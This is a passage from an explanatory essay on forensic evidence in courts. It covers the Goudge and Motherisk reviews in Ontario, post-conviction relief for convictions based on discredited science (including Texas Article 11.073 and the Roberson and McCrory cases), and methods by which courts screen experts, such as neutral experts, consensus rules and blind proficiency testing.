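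Goudge's questions are good, but he gave up on testing too easily. A death can't be repeated, but researchers could test pathologists in a black-box study, using photographs of wounds whose cause is known, such as those from witnessed dog attacks. Smith would probably have done badly on such a test. But in court he could have answered most of Goudge's questions confidently, and a judge would have needed another pathologist to see what was wrong with his answers.

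The Supreme Court returned to the test in *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton Co.* (2015), a dispute about accountants. It confirmed that a judge first applies the four *Mohan* conditions and, if the science is novel or contested, must also find it reliable for its intended use. The judge then weighs the benefits of admitting the evidence against the risks, and considers reliability again, whatever the field.

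The Court also ruled that an expert must be able and willing to give the court fair, objective and non-partisan help. A sworn statement to that effect is usually enough, unless the other side shows a realistic reason for concern. A judge should exclude a witness for bias only in very clear cases. Lesser bias counts in the later weighing.

This probably would not have stopped Smith. He told the inquiry that when he began, he did not understand that his duty was to assist the court impartially, not to support the prosecution. A judge might have learned this by asking him about his duty, but most witnesses know how to answer that question. Asking what forensic training he had completed would have been more useful, because he had completed none.

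### What changed, and Motherisk

Goudge made 169 recommendations. He asked Ontario to build a professional forensic pathology service with proper training, certification and funding, and to put the chief coroner's office under an independent governing council. He told pathologists to "think truth" and to accept an undetermined cause of death if the evidence led to one. He also proposed a code of conduct for experts in criminal cases and a review of old convictions based on shaken-baby diagnoses.

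Ontario acted quickly on much of this. The new chief coroner said that by the time the report appeared, a second pathologist was already reviewing each autopsy in criminally suspicious cases, according to Medindia's *Canadian Inquiry Blasts Pathologist for Faulty Findings Leading to Prosecution of Parents*. A 2009 law created the pathology service, a register of approved pathologists and an oversight council, though the council only advises the chief coroner's office. Frank Addario, head of the Criminal Lawyers' Association, told Law Times that people accused in child deaths also needed more legal aid, because without it the defense still could not pay for its own expert. In 2011 the medical regulator revoked Smith's license.

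In *The Goudge Inquiry*, Sossin (2014) treated the inquiry as a possible model of how such commissions succeed. In October 2014, an Ontario appeals court threw out a mother's convictions for giving her toddler cocaine because new evidence had undermined the hair test behind them. The test came from Motherisk, a laboratory at SickKids.

Motherisk tested hair for drug and alcohol use, mainly for child protection agencies deciding whether parents could keep their children. Between 2005 and 2015 it tested more than 16,000 people for these agencies. Until 2010 it generally relied on a quick screening test that can react to the wrong substance, and did not confirm the results with a more precise one. Susan Lang, a retired appeal judge, reviewed the laboratory and concluded in December 2015 that its hair tests had been inadequate and unreliable for use in court. Its leaders had no forensic training,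 and the hospital, SickKids, had not supervised them properly. SickKids had closed the laboratory that spring, more than six years after Goudge's report.

The inquiry's lessons seem to have lasted in death investigation, where Ontario wrote them into law. Motherisk was not under the coroner's authority, so the new service and register did not cover it. Goudge had warned judges that a technique good enough for treating patients may not be good enough for court, which applied directly to Motherisk. But many child protection cases end by agreement, and parents could seldom afford an expert, so they had little chance of raising the point. Levy (2008), a blog that followed the Smith affair closely, had published a warning from the defense lawyer Alan Gold that other forensic fields had the same problems.

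A later commission led by Judith Beaman, a former judge, reviewed 1,271 child protection cases. It found that Motherisk's tests had substantially affected the outcome in 56 of them, and few of those families got their children back.

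## Reopening convictions after the science is discredited

Like the families separated because of Motherisk's tests, prisoners convicted on discredited science may gain little from an official finding that the science was bad. Scientists can reject a method in a single report, but each conviction based on it stands until the prisoner persuades a court to reopen the case. By the time a method is rejected, the ordinary appeal has usually ended, so the prisoner has to rely on habeas corpus, a proceeding to challenge unlawful detention, or a similar state procedure.

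### Five obstacles

Courts start from finality, the principle that a case should end. Witnesses die and police lose evidence, so a second trial forty years later may be less accurate than the first, and the victim's family has to sit through another trial. But this argument depends on the first jury having had sound evidence to weigh.

Since 1996, state prisoners have had one year to ask a federal court for habeas corpus. The year usually runs from the end of the direct appeal, or from the date when the prisoner could have discovered the facts behind the claim. Scientific opinion shifts over decades, so the date of discovery is hard to fix. A court may reject an early petition because experts still accept the method, or reject one filed after a consensus forms because the first critical article appeared years earlier. The U.S. Supreme Court excuses a late filing if new evidence makes it likely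 that no reasonable juror would have convicted, but few prisoners have evidence that strong.

Most states allow a new trial for newly discovered evidence. Typically, the defense must show that it could not have found the evidence before trial with reasonable effort, that the evidence does more than discredit a witness, and that it would probably change the verdict. In a bite-mark case, prosecutors can argue that the mark and the photographs were available at trial and that a later study merely contradicts the expert. The fire scientist's report in the Willingham case failed this test.

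A prisoner who proves a constitutional error can still lose if the court finds the error harmless. In federal habeas cases, the conviction normally stands unless the error had a substantial and injurious effect on the verdict, a harder standard for the prisoner to meet than the one on direct appeal.

Finally, if a state court has already rejected a claim, a federal judge can't overturn the conviction merely because the state court was wrong. The state court's decision must have been unreasonable, either in applying law that the U.S. Supreme Court had clearly established or in determining the facts.

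### The question the Supreme Court has not answered

Prosecutors violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, if they win a conviction with testimony they know is false. In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to a prosecutor who had let a witness's lie go uncorrected. The Court has never decided whether a conviction also violates due process if everyone believed the expert at the time and scientists later rejected the method.

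Supporters of extending the rule argue that false testimony misleads a jury just as much when the prosecutor doesn't know it is false. Opponents argue that the Constitution guarantees a fair process rather than a correct result, and that a prosecutor who relied on accepted science acted fairly. Courts would also have to decide how far scientific opinion must move before they overturn a verdict. The Supreme Court has been just as cautious about innocence, which it has never recognized as a ground for relief on its own.

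In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal on this question from Charles McCrory, an Alabama prisoner. According to Davis Vanguard, which summarizes an essay by the legal editor Kathrina Szymborski Wolfkot, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that hundreds or even thousands of innocent people might still be in prison because of science that experts have since rejected. She urged the states to give them an efficient way to return to court.

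### The Texas statute

Texas passed such a law in 2013. A brief by the Texas Defender Service (2026), a nonprofit that represents people facing the death penalty, explains that *Ex parte Robbins* had exposed the gap the law addressed. A medical examiner told Neal Robbins's jury that a child had died of asphyxiation, but the examiner's office later changed the cause of death to "undetermined." In 2011 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, refused to grant Robbins a new trial because he had to prove that the original testimony was false, and "undetermined" meant it could still be true.

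Under the statute, Article 11.073 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a prisoner no longer has to prove this. A claim goes through these steps:

1. The prisoner presents relevant scientific evidence that was unavailable at trial or that contradicts the prosecution's scientific evidence.
2. The prisoner shows that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered it in time. The court considers whether the field, the method or a testifying expert's own opinion has changed since the trial.
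3. The evidence must be admissible at a trial held today.
4. The court decides whether, with this evidence, the jury more likely than not would have declined to convict.
5. A prisoner who has applied before must also show that the evidence was unavailable then.

The trial court normally hears the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the Court of Criminal Appeals decides. Robbins applied again days after the law took effect and won a new trial in 2014. In 2015, legislators added the reference to an expert's own opinion, after the court had questioned whether an expert's change of mind counted.

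The law's best-known success is the case of Steven Chaney, which also prompted the Texas review of bite-mark comparison. At his 1987 murder trial in Dallas, nine witnesses gave him an alibi, but a dentist put the chance that someone else had left the bite at "one to a million." The dentist later conceded that science did not support this figure. Chaney left prison in 2015 after 28 years. In 2018 the Court of Criminal Appeals granted him relief under the new law, partly because the dentists' certifying board no longer allowed such identifications, and also found that he was actually innocent.

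Chaney's success was unusual. Texas Defender Service's *An Unfulfilled Promise* reviews the 74 applications that the court decided from September 2013 through December 2023.

| Applicants | Applications | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentenced to death | 25 | 0 |
| Serving other sentences | 49 | 15 |
| With a lawyer | 55 | 14 |
| Without a lawyer | 19 | 1 |

None of the 15 successful applications came from death row. If the court had picked the 15 at random, the chance of that would have been less than one in 1,000. Death-row prisoners are more likely to have applied before and therefore face the extra requirement for repeat applicants, so the result doesn't prove that the court is hostile to them. The court rejected 28 of the 74 applications on procedural grounds, without examining the evidence, and 23 of those came from people on death row or without a lawyer.

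The Texas Defender Service also argues that in practice the court requires proof of innocence, because 10 of the 15 successful applicants had offered evidence of innocence or won on that ground as well. This is weaker evidence than the death-row figures, because people who can prove their innocence would do well under any standard. DNA claims made up 43 percent of the applications and 73 percent of the successes.

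The record in death-penalty cases had not improved by mid-2026. Charles Flores invoked the statute several times to challenge testimony from a witness who changed her recollection after an investigator hypnotized her. The Texas court denied his claims or dismissed them without considering the merits, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his appeal in June (Ashby, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate's hypnosis appeal*).

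A jury sentenced Melissa Lucio to death over the 2007 death of her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, from a head injury. The defense said Mariah had fallen down a staircase and that a clotting disorder accounted for her bruises. In 2024 the judge who had presided at the trial found Lucio actually innocent. He concluded that new science undermined the state's evidence and that prosecutors had presented false testimony, according to CBS News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*. The appeals court rejected his recommendation in her favor.

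On September 24, 2026, the Court of Criminal Appeals rejected the judge's findings 5–4. Texas Public Radio's *Appeals court rejects finding* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the findings "exclusively reflect Applicant's interpretation of the evidence." One judge in the majority wrote that the disorder alone could not explain the bruising. A dissenting judge criticized the court for ignoring the prosecution's admission that it had withheld important evidence. Lucio's lawyers plan to go to the federal courts.

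### Robert Roberson and the shaken-baby dispute

In 2002 Robert Roberson took his unresponsive two-year-old daughter, Nikki, to a hospital in East Texas. She died, and the state's medical experts told a jury that only violent shaking or a blow could explain her condition. The jury convicted him in 2003, and he has been on death row since.

Doctors traditionally diagnosed shaken baby syndrome from bleeding around the brain, bleeding at the back of the eyes, and brain swelling. For years, many treated the combination as near proof of abuse, even when a child had no other injuries. Critics say that disease, clotting disorders and accidental falls can cause the same findings. They also say that many of the supporting studies were circular, because the researchers had used these findings to decide which children had been abused. In 2016, a Swedish agency that reviews medical evidence found too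 little good research to judge how accurately the three findings identify shaking.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical organizations defend the diagnosis, which they now call abusive head trauma. They say competent doctors never rely on the three findings alone, but also consider fractures, bruises and the caregiver's account, and rule out diseases. They also point to caregivers who have confessed to shaking a child. They criticized the Swedish review for excluding too many studies.

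Both sides accept that shaking can kill a baby, but they disagree about how reliably a doctor can infer it afterward. That reliability is hard to measure because nobody can run an experiment on infants. Confessions are the closest thing to confirmation, but some are false, and a parent may admit to shaking a child to get a lighter sentence. Defenders of the diagnosis have a good case when a child has other injuries that suggest abuse, but a much weaker one when the three findings are the only evidence.

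Roberson's lawyers say that Nikki had severe pneumonia and that doctors had given her drugs that suppress breathing and are now considered unsuitable for young children. Three medical experts who reviewed her records agreed that she died of a lung infection. The staff who thought Roberson strangely unemotional did not know that he was autistic. The lead detective, Brian Wharton, now believes Roberson is innocent. According to Davis Vanguard's *New Scientific Evidence Could Reopen Robert Roberson Death Penalty Case in Texas* (2026), the state's attorney argues that there was plenty of evidence against Roberson apart from shaken baby syndrome. The medical experts at his trial had offered a blow as an alternative to shaking, so discrediting the shaking theory may not settle his case.

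The courts have considered Roberson's claim for a decade. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that the Court of Criminal Appeals stopped his execution in 2016 so that a judge could hear the new evidence. The judge recommended denying relief, and the court agreed in 2023. His execution was next scheduled for October 17, 2024. The day before, state legislators subpoenaed him to testify about the 2013 law on a date after the scheduled execution, which blocked it.

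Eight days before that date, the same court had granted a new trial to Andrew Roark, a Dallas man convicted on a shaken-baby diagnosis. It held that the new science would more likely than not have changed the outcome. *They were exonerated in shaken baby cases* (Landers, 2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the case that November and that a Michigan judge cleared another father, Josh Burns, within a week. In November 2025, New Jersey's highest court excluded testimony that shaking without impact had injured two children. It applied a general acceptance test and held that the state had shown acceptance of the theory among pediatricians but not among specialists in the mechanics of injury.

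On October 9, 2025, a week before Roberson's third execution date, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals stayed the execution and told a lower court to consider whether the Roark ruling applied to him. In April 2026, Judge Austin Reeve Jackson asked both sides for written arguments. The defense filed in June, but KTBB's *New development for death row inmate* reports that the state missed the deadline and asked for more time. The case was still pending later that summer. *Seeking Justice for Robert Roberson*, a page by the anti-death-penalty group TCADP, notes that the Court of Criminal Appeals will make the final decision, whatever Jackson recommends.

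### McCrory, Granillo and Lyons

In 2026, courts in three other states granted relief for three different legal reasons.

Someone beat and stabbed Charles McCrory's wife, Julie, to death in Andalusia, Alabama, in 1985. The medical examiner found two small marks on her arm, together no wider than a penny, and took them for a bite. Richard Souviron, a well-known forensic dentist, wrote before the trial that two teeth were normally too few for a positive identification. According to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that describes the later ruling in detail, he still identified McCrory at trial but eventually withdrew that testimony.

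Alabama also had evidence that McCrory was having an affair, and two witnesses who said they had seen his vehicle outside the house before dawn. His fingerprints were in the house, but he had lived there until recently. The state's appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that even without the dentist's testimony, jurors could have compared the photographs with a mold of McCrory's teeth and seen a match themselves. The California court in *Marx* had made much the same argument in 1975.

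On September 21, 2026, Chief U.S. District Judge R. Austin Huffaker Jr. granted McCrory habeas corpus. He concluded that bite-mark identification "amounts to nothing more than rank speculation" (Segura and Smith, 2026, *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder*). He found that the testimony had made the trial fundamentally unfair, and that the state court had been unreasonable about both the law and the facts. He wrote that the idea that jurors could do the comparison themselves "blinks reality." Jurors should not make a comparison unaided when it is too unreliable for an expert to present.

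Huffaker gave Alabama 180 days to begin a new trial or release McCrory, but the period starts only when his order becomes final. In October the state attorney general asked him to reconsider. McCrory's lawyers had asked for his release on bond, and no ruling on either request had been reported by October 30. Alabama can also appeal. It has an obvious argument because a federal judge may enforce only clearly established law, and the Supreme Court has never held that a conviction based on later-discredited science violates due process. Huffaker relied on the broader right to a fundamentally fair trial, and a higher court may think that too general.

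Hawaii's Supreme Court avoided this difficulty by relying on the state constitution. In the summer of 2026 it ruled that Daniel Granillo's 1990 convictions for kidnapping and sexual assault violated his right to a fair trial because they depended substantially on discredited hair and fiber evidence. An intermediate court had applied the newly discovered evidence test, but the Supreme Court used the standard for knowingly false evidence, which is easier for a prisoner to meet. The best argument for a stricter test is that the prosecution acted in good faith. Justice Todd Eddins answered that Granillo was "not less wrongly convicted because everyone in 1990 acted in good faith," which is persuasive if the purpose is to correct a verdict rather than punish a prosecutor. The ruling binds only Hawaii's courts.

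Robert Lyons, who was serving life without parole for the 1989 murder of Lori Stabenow at a hotel in Eugene, Oregon, relied on a statute to challenge his conviction. A detective's personal dentist, who had no forensic training, had made models of Lyons's teeth and put them directly on the bite marks. Lyons's lawyers argued that this could have altered the marks and transferred his saliva to them, and that nobody had told the defense about it. Michael West had done much the same to the child in the Duncan case.

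In 2025 Oregon widened the grounds for challenging a conviction based on discredited forensic evidence. Lyons became the first person to have a conviction vacated under that law, and he left jail on July 17, 2026, after 37 years in custody. KLCC's *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* reports that legislators passed another law in 2026, Senate Bill 1515, aimed specifically at bite marks, hair microscopy and bullet comparison. The remaining evidence against Lyons includes his wallet, which police found in Stabenow's room, and his DNA on one of her fingernails. He says he found her on the floor, thought she was drunk and lifted her onto the bed. The judge who released him called the prosecution's case entirely circumstantial but left the original charges in place.

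California, Connecticut, Michigan, Nevada and Wyoming have also passed statutes for reopening convictions based on disproven science. In other states, a prisoner in Lyons's position has to use the ordinary rules or persuade a court to do what Hawaii's court did.

### When a conviction falls

Vacating a conviction cancels the verdict but usually leaves the charges in place, so prosecutors can retry the case, offer a plea bargain or drop the charges. No court has found Lyons or McCrory innocent. Lyons is free but still under indictment, and McCrory remains in prison although a judge has ruled his conviction unconstitutional.

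A finding of innocence goes further than vacating a conviction and usually requires proof that points away from the defendant, such as another man's DNA. Discrediting an expert seldom provides that proof. If the bite-mark evidence is worthless, the remaining evidence against the defendant may be substantial or almost nonexistent. Chaney received a finding of innocence, which can also matter for compensation. When the state's main evidence was invalid and nobody knows who committed the crime, it is wrong to call a vacated conviction an exoneration, as people sometimes do, or a release on a technicality, as prosecutors sometimes do.

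### What exonerations can measure

The National Registry of Exonerations, a database of American cases since 1989, counts only people whom officials have cleared after new evidence of innocence emerged. It listed 3,470 exonerations when the Texas Defender Service published its report in 2024, and DNA evidence had figured in 594 of them, about one in six. Morgan's study of faulty forensic evidence covered 732 cases, roughly a quarter of the exonerations on record at the time. The registry had also recorded at least 32 exonerations of parents and caregivers in shaken-baby cases.

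Morgan reviewed the forensic examinations in his cases one by one and sorted the errors into five types:

- A forensic report misstated the scientific basis of an examination.
- An examiner matched or classified the evidence incorrectly.
- An expert misstated the results in testimony.
- A lawyer or judge caused the error, for example by keeping out forensic evidence that favored the defendant.
- Somebody failed to collect, preserve, test or report evidence.

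Many of the examinations contained no error, so the registry's label doesn't mean that all the forensic work in a case was bad. Even where there was an error, the defendant might still have been convicted without it, since mistaken witnesses and false confessions often contributed too.

Exonerations are a biased sample of wrongful convictions because somebody has to find the mistake and prove it. Suppose bite-mark testimony and arson testimony each put 100 innocent people in prison. If 40 of the bite-mark cases still have saliva that a laboratory can test, and DNA can't help in any of the arson cases, far more bite-mark errors will appear in the National Registry of Exonerations, even though both methods convicted the same number of innocent people. Prisoners serving long sentences also have more time to find lawyers. Someone who pleaded guilty to a minor drug offense has little reason to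 spend years reopening the case, and the registry excludes mass dismissals after laboratory scandals from its main count.

Death sentences partly avoid this bias because lawyers scrutinize them more closely than other convictions. Samuel Gross and colleagues used them in a 2014 paper to estimate that at least 4.1 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. Their method depends on years of that scrutiny, so the estimate may not hold for burglary or drug convictions.

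### Why it takes decades

Part of the delay arose because no national scientific body had examined bite-mark comparison when McCrory went to prison in 1985, and the National Academy of Sciences did not publish its criticism of the method until 2009. McCrory then waited another 17 years for a court to act on that report, as did Granillo and Lyons, who were both convicted in 1990.

During those years, the prisoner had to do most of the work of challenging the conviction. The Constitution gives no general right to a free lawyer after the first appeal, and the Texas figures suggest how badly people do without one. A prisoner may not even learn that scientists have rejected the method used at the trial, because no official is usually responsible for checking old cases and notifying those affected. The FBI's hair review was a partial exception.

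Under these rules, lawyers may also spend years arguing about whether the prisoner could have raised the question sooner before a judge considers whether the method works. The state usually opposes the claim, and an appeal can add several more years even after a prisoner wins. Each court decides only the case in front of it, so Duncan's victory in Louisiana did not require anyone in Alabama to reconsider McCrory's conviction.

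Courts can act faster when they address many convictions together, as the Massachusetts high court did after the chemist Annie Dookhan's fraud. Courts have handled bite-mark convictions one at a time, even though an invalid method can affect as many cases as a dishonest chemist can.

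## Ways to screen an expert without judging the method

A judge who can't tell whether bite-mark comparison works can still find out who is paying the dentist, whether other scientists agree with him, and how often he has been right before. Philosophers disagree about how much weight these clues deserve. Courts and laboratories have tried to get better ones by using neutral experts and by giving examiners tests that they mistake for real casework.

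### Five clues for a novice

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how someone who knows nothing about a field can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, each of which could have misled a court in a case that went wrong.

| Evidence | What a novice can check | Where it would have misled |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether one expert answers the other's points and gets no answer in return | Willingham's lawyers called no fire expert, so nobody answered the investigator |
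| Agreement | How many other experts take the same side | Four examiners matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint |
| Credentials and ratings | What other experts think of this one | Charles Smith directed a hospital's forensic unit |
| Interests and biases | Whether the expert gains from the answer | FBI hair examiners were salaried and earned no fee for a match |
| Track record | How often the expert has been right | The Willingham investigator cited over 1,000 fires, but seldom learned their true causes |

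Goldman argues that a novice can compare two experts without following their technical arguments. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can also seem quick and well informed. Comparing experts is also impossible in most criminal trials, because only the prosecution has one.

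He treats credentials as a form of agreement, because certifying bodies approve people who have mastered their methods and accept their basic beliefs. A board of forensic dentists that believes in bite-mark comparison tends to certify dentists who believe in it too.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs as evidence that interests matter. It found that 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may also have chosen to study their more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, which is hard for outsiders to see. Koehler, for example, lists nine organizations that objected to PCAST's 2016 report, including the FBI and the national prosecutors' association. A judge who only counted organizations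 would have sided with them without noticing that most of them produced or used the evidence in question.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. Novices can therefore learn to trust astronomers without learning astronomy. Forensic casework rarely offers such a check. A conviction doesn't confirm the examiner's answer, because the jury may have relied on that answer to convict. DNA exonerations do provide a check, but usually decades later.

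### Brewer's coin toss

Scott Brewer's *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998) is more pessimistic. Brewer imagines asking a dozen non-mathematicians to decide whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and says courts do something disturbingly similar.

*Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) describes four methods that Brewer considers for evaluating experts. Jurors can't second-guess the science, because they don't understand it. They can look for contradictions, but few mistakes are obvious enough for a layperson to catch. They can judge an expert's manner, but confidence has no particular connection with being right. To judge credentials, they need another expert to tell them which ones matter, and then a reason to trust that expert. Opposing experts also often have equally good credentials. Brewer concludes that when sincere experts with similar credentials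 disagree, a nonexpert will on average do no better than a coin toss.

He thinks such a verdict is illegitimate even if it happens to be correct, just as it would be wrong to decide by coin toss whether a traffic light was red. He would give the decision to people with both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon replies that no judge can be an expert in every field, and proposes a permanent office of scientists inside the federal courts. These scientists would decide scientific questions before trial and testify during it.

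Brewer's argument is strongest when two experts are evenly matched on everything a juror can see. It doesn't cover cases where one expert has passed a hundred tests and the other has taken none. Goldman concedes that a juror can't collect track records during a trial, so someone would have to collect them beforehand.

### When agreement counts

Agreement is tempting evidence because counting experts requires no science. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show when it is worth anything. Let H be the claim that two fingerprints match, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The combined ratio is:

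(P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)) × (P(Y believes H | X does, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, and not H))

The second part measures what Y adds. This part equals 1, meaning Y adds nothing, if Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. This can happen even if Y doesn't always copy X.

Suppose an examiner declares a match in 90 percent of comparisons of prints from the same finger and 10 percent of comparisons of prints from different fingers. One examiner's match then has a likelihood ratio of 9. The table shows what happens when five such examiners all declare a match, starting from odds of 1 to 100 that the prints came from the same finger.

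| Who declares a match | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the match is right |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 9 | 8% |
| Five whose errors are independent | 59,049 | 99.8% |
| Five who always give the same answer | 9 | 8% |
| Five who are mostly independent, but who are all fooled by 1 in 100 different-finger pairs | 59 | 37% |

In the last row, each examiner still has a 10 percent false-positive rate, but one pair in 100 produces a false positive from every examiner. That overlap removes nearly all the value of the extra opinions. Even a thousand more examiners could not raise the ratio above 100.

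Bite-mark dentists were close to the case in the third row, because they had learned the same untested assumptions. Fingerprint examiners may do better. In the FBI study that followed the Mayfield error, no two examiners made a false match on the same pair of prints, so a second examiner who didn't know the first answer would probably have caught all six false matches. In the Mayfield case, the later FBI examiners knew that a colleague had already declared a match. A court should therefore ask what the second expert knew beforehand, and whether both experts learned the method from the same people.

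### Experts who lean toward the side that hired them

Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to the prosecution or the defense and gave them files on sex offenders. The experts scored each offender on two standard measures. One was a checklist of psychopathic traits that requires considerable judgment, and the other was based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

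Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap, on the checklist, was 0.85 of a standard deviation, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80 percent of the defense experts. The gaps were generally smaller on the more factual measure. Murrie's group had earlier seen a similar pattern in real Texas commitment trials, but the lawyers there could have picked experts who already leaned their way, a possibility that random assignment rules out.

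The experts never interviewed the offenders and did not expect to be cross-examined, so the effect may be larger or smaller in court. It may also depend on the evidence. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter (2016) asked 100 specialists in children's testimony to review a police interview with a child. The testimony the specialists planned favored the side that had hired them, but only when the interview was not badly flawed. That limit is not very reassuring, because cases that go to trial are often the less clear-cut ones.

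### Court-appointed experts

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert. Either side may question the expert before trial and cross-examine them at trial. The judge needs to know which field can answer the question and who in that field has no stake in the result. The parties pay the expert in most civil cases, and public funds cover the fee in criminal cases.

The best-known example is the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said their implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, and juries had awarded some of them millions of dollars. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal lawsuits, appointed a panel of an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. A separate committee had helped him find candidates. The panel reported in 1998 that the research did not show that the implants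 caused such diseases, and a committee of the Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion the next year.

The panel took about two years and cost roughly $800,000, which was reasonable for thousands of lawsuits but would be far too much for one burglary case. Pointer also had the panelists' testimony recorded so that other courts could use it. Plaintiffs later attacked one panelist's financial ties to a manufacturer, but Pointer refused to throw out the report. The panel also answered only the question it was asked, which did not cover the rare lymphoma that regulators have since linked to some textured implants.

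Judges seldom appoint their own experts. In a survey by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging (1993), about a fifth of federal trial judges had ever done so, most of them only once. Some judges recognized the need too late or were reluctant to interfere with the lawyers' presentation of the case. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome almost always agreed with that expert's advice, which is worrying if the expert is wrong. The court-appointed examiner in the Mayfield case confirmed the false match. A neutral expert isn't under pressure to favor the side that hired them, but can still make an error common to the field.

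### Asking what the field believes

In *The Consensus Rule*, the law professor Edward Cheng (2022) argues that courts should ask jurors what the scientific community believes instead of asking them scientific questions. For example, a jury would decide whether scientists believe that a drug causes a disease. If they do, the jury would have to accept that answer, but if scientists were still divided, the jury could decide for itself.

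This resembles Frye, but under Cheng's rule the jury decides what the field accepts, and its finding settles the scientific question rather than only whether the expert may testify. He points out that malpractice juries have traditionally deferred to doctors' customs in a similar way. Lawyers could prove a consensus with testimony, reports by scientific bodies or systematic reviews. The court would need to know which community to ask. Gathering the evidence should cost less than convening a new panel.

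Cheng admits that his rule would have let bite-mark experts testify unchecked before critics emerged. Judges following it would even have ignored the first serious critics of handwriting comparison, three law and psychology professors who published in 1989. He replies that no other legal test did better, and that judges couldn't have known which critics were right. He also rejects an exception for fields that look obviously unscientific, because judges would use it too often. He thinks traditional forensic examiners have not been entitled to deference since the national reports of 2009 and 2016, but he would still let juries hear the examiners.

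Cheng's concession may be too generous to the courts. Most forensic dentists became confident about bite marks on skin only after judges accepted the evidence. A court that asked them at the time of *People v. Marx* would probably have received the right answer, but would have received the wrong one ten years later. His rule works badly when courts have helped to create the consensus, or when everyone in the community makes a living from the method.

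The sociologist Robert Evans accepts looking for consensus but would keep the admissibility hearing and have judges use consensus to decide which experts may testify. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus* (Caudill and colleagues, 2024) also gives the task to judges. Having judges do it seems better for criminal cases, where a jury that hears only the prosecution's expert may never learn that scientists disagree.

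### Independent commissions

A commission can look beyond the field and spend years on a question that a judge must settle in days. The court then needs to know only who served on the commission, whether they had a stake in the outcome, and what they concluded. Such bodies found the flaws in bullet-lead comparison, bite-mark comparison and the Motherisk hair tests.

But somebody has to ask for the review, usually after a scandal, and prisoners may wait years for the answer. Politicians can interfere, as Governor Rick Perry did in the Willingham inquiry, and judges can ignore the findings. Examiners' groups complained that PCAST had left practitioners out. The complaint has some merit, because practitioners know how casework differs from an experiment, but a commission can hear from them without letting them decide whether their own method works.

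### What examiners know about the case

In 2006 Itiel Dror and David Charlton tested whether information about a case could change a fingerprint examiner's judgment. They gave six experienced examiners eight pairs of prints each. The examiners had judged these pairs years earlier in real cases but did not know it. For half the pairs, the researchers added a detail that suggested the earlier answer was wrong, such as a confession or news that the suspect had been in custody at the time of the crime.

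The examiners changed four of 24 decisions when they had contextual information, and two of 24 when they didn't. Four of the six examiners changed at least one answer. The experiment is too small to prove that context biases examiners, though people often cite it as proof. Even if context had no effect, at least four of the six changes would fall in the context group by chance about a third of the time. The experiment provides firmer evidence that experienced examiners sometimes contradicted themselves even without new information.

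Later results are mixed but mostly support the concern. Lisa Hall and Emma Player (2008) gave 70 London examiners the same print with a report of either a forgery or a murder. Many in the murder group said the report had affected them, but their conclusions were no different from the forgery group's. In a 2019 review, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko found that information about the suspect or the crime had influenced examiners in nine of the eleven studies that tested it.

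Laboratories can reduce bias by controlling the order in which examiners receive information. A case manager reads the police file and passes on only what the examiner needs. The examiner records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, and has to document any later change. A judge can check that this was done by reading the dated notes, without knowing anything about fingerprints. The procedure takes some staff time, which small laboratories have more trouble sparing. It prevents errors more than it catches them, and it can't make an invalid method valid. For example, a dentist can't match teeth to a bruise that didn't record them, even if the dentist knows nothing about the suspect.

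Some experts do need context, such as pathologists, who want to know where a body was found and what witnesses saw. In a 2021 experiment by Dror and colleagues, 133 pathologists judged a child's death from identical medical findings. They were more likely to call it homicide if the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Critics objected that the study had changed race and caregiver together, and that a boyfriend's presence is a real risk factor. Even if it is, jurors should weigh it in their prior odds, and they may count it twice if the pathologist has already used it.

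### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center took over the city's police laboratory in 2014, after years of scandal, and runs it independently of the police. In 2015 it began adding made-up cases to its examiners' work. Staff who deal with the police prepare the evidence and paperwork, so the examiners have no obvious way to tell a test from a real case. The laboratory knows the right answer in advance, which it doesn't when it retests finished samples.

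By the end of 2018 the center had submitted 973 blind samples. Examiners had completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests. A later report covered 144 blind fingerprint cases containing 376 prints. Examiners made no false matches, though they did make other kinds of errors. The true false-match rate could still be about 2 percent of cases, so a court shouldn't treat it as zero.

A judge needs to know only how many tests such a program gave, how many of them examiners recognized as tests, and how many they got wrong. These numbers come close to the track record Goldman wanted. The tests are also harder to prepare for than black-box studies, whose volunteers know researchers are watching.

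Few other laboratories run blind tests as Houston does. In a 2014 federal survey, about 10 percent of public crime laboratories reported using them. The tests require realistic made-up cases and cooperation from police, and in a small laboratory, examiners who talk directly to detectives may quickly spot a fake. Good results in Houston are also weak evidence of how well a laboratory elsewhere performs.

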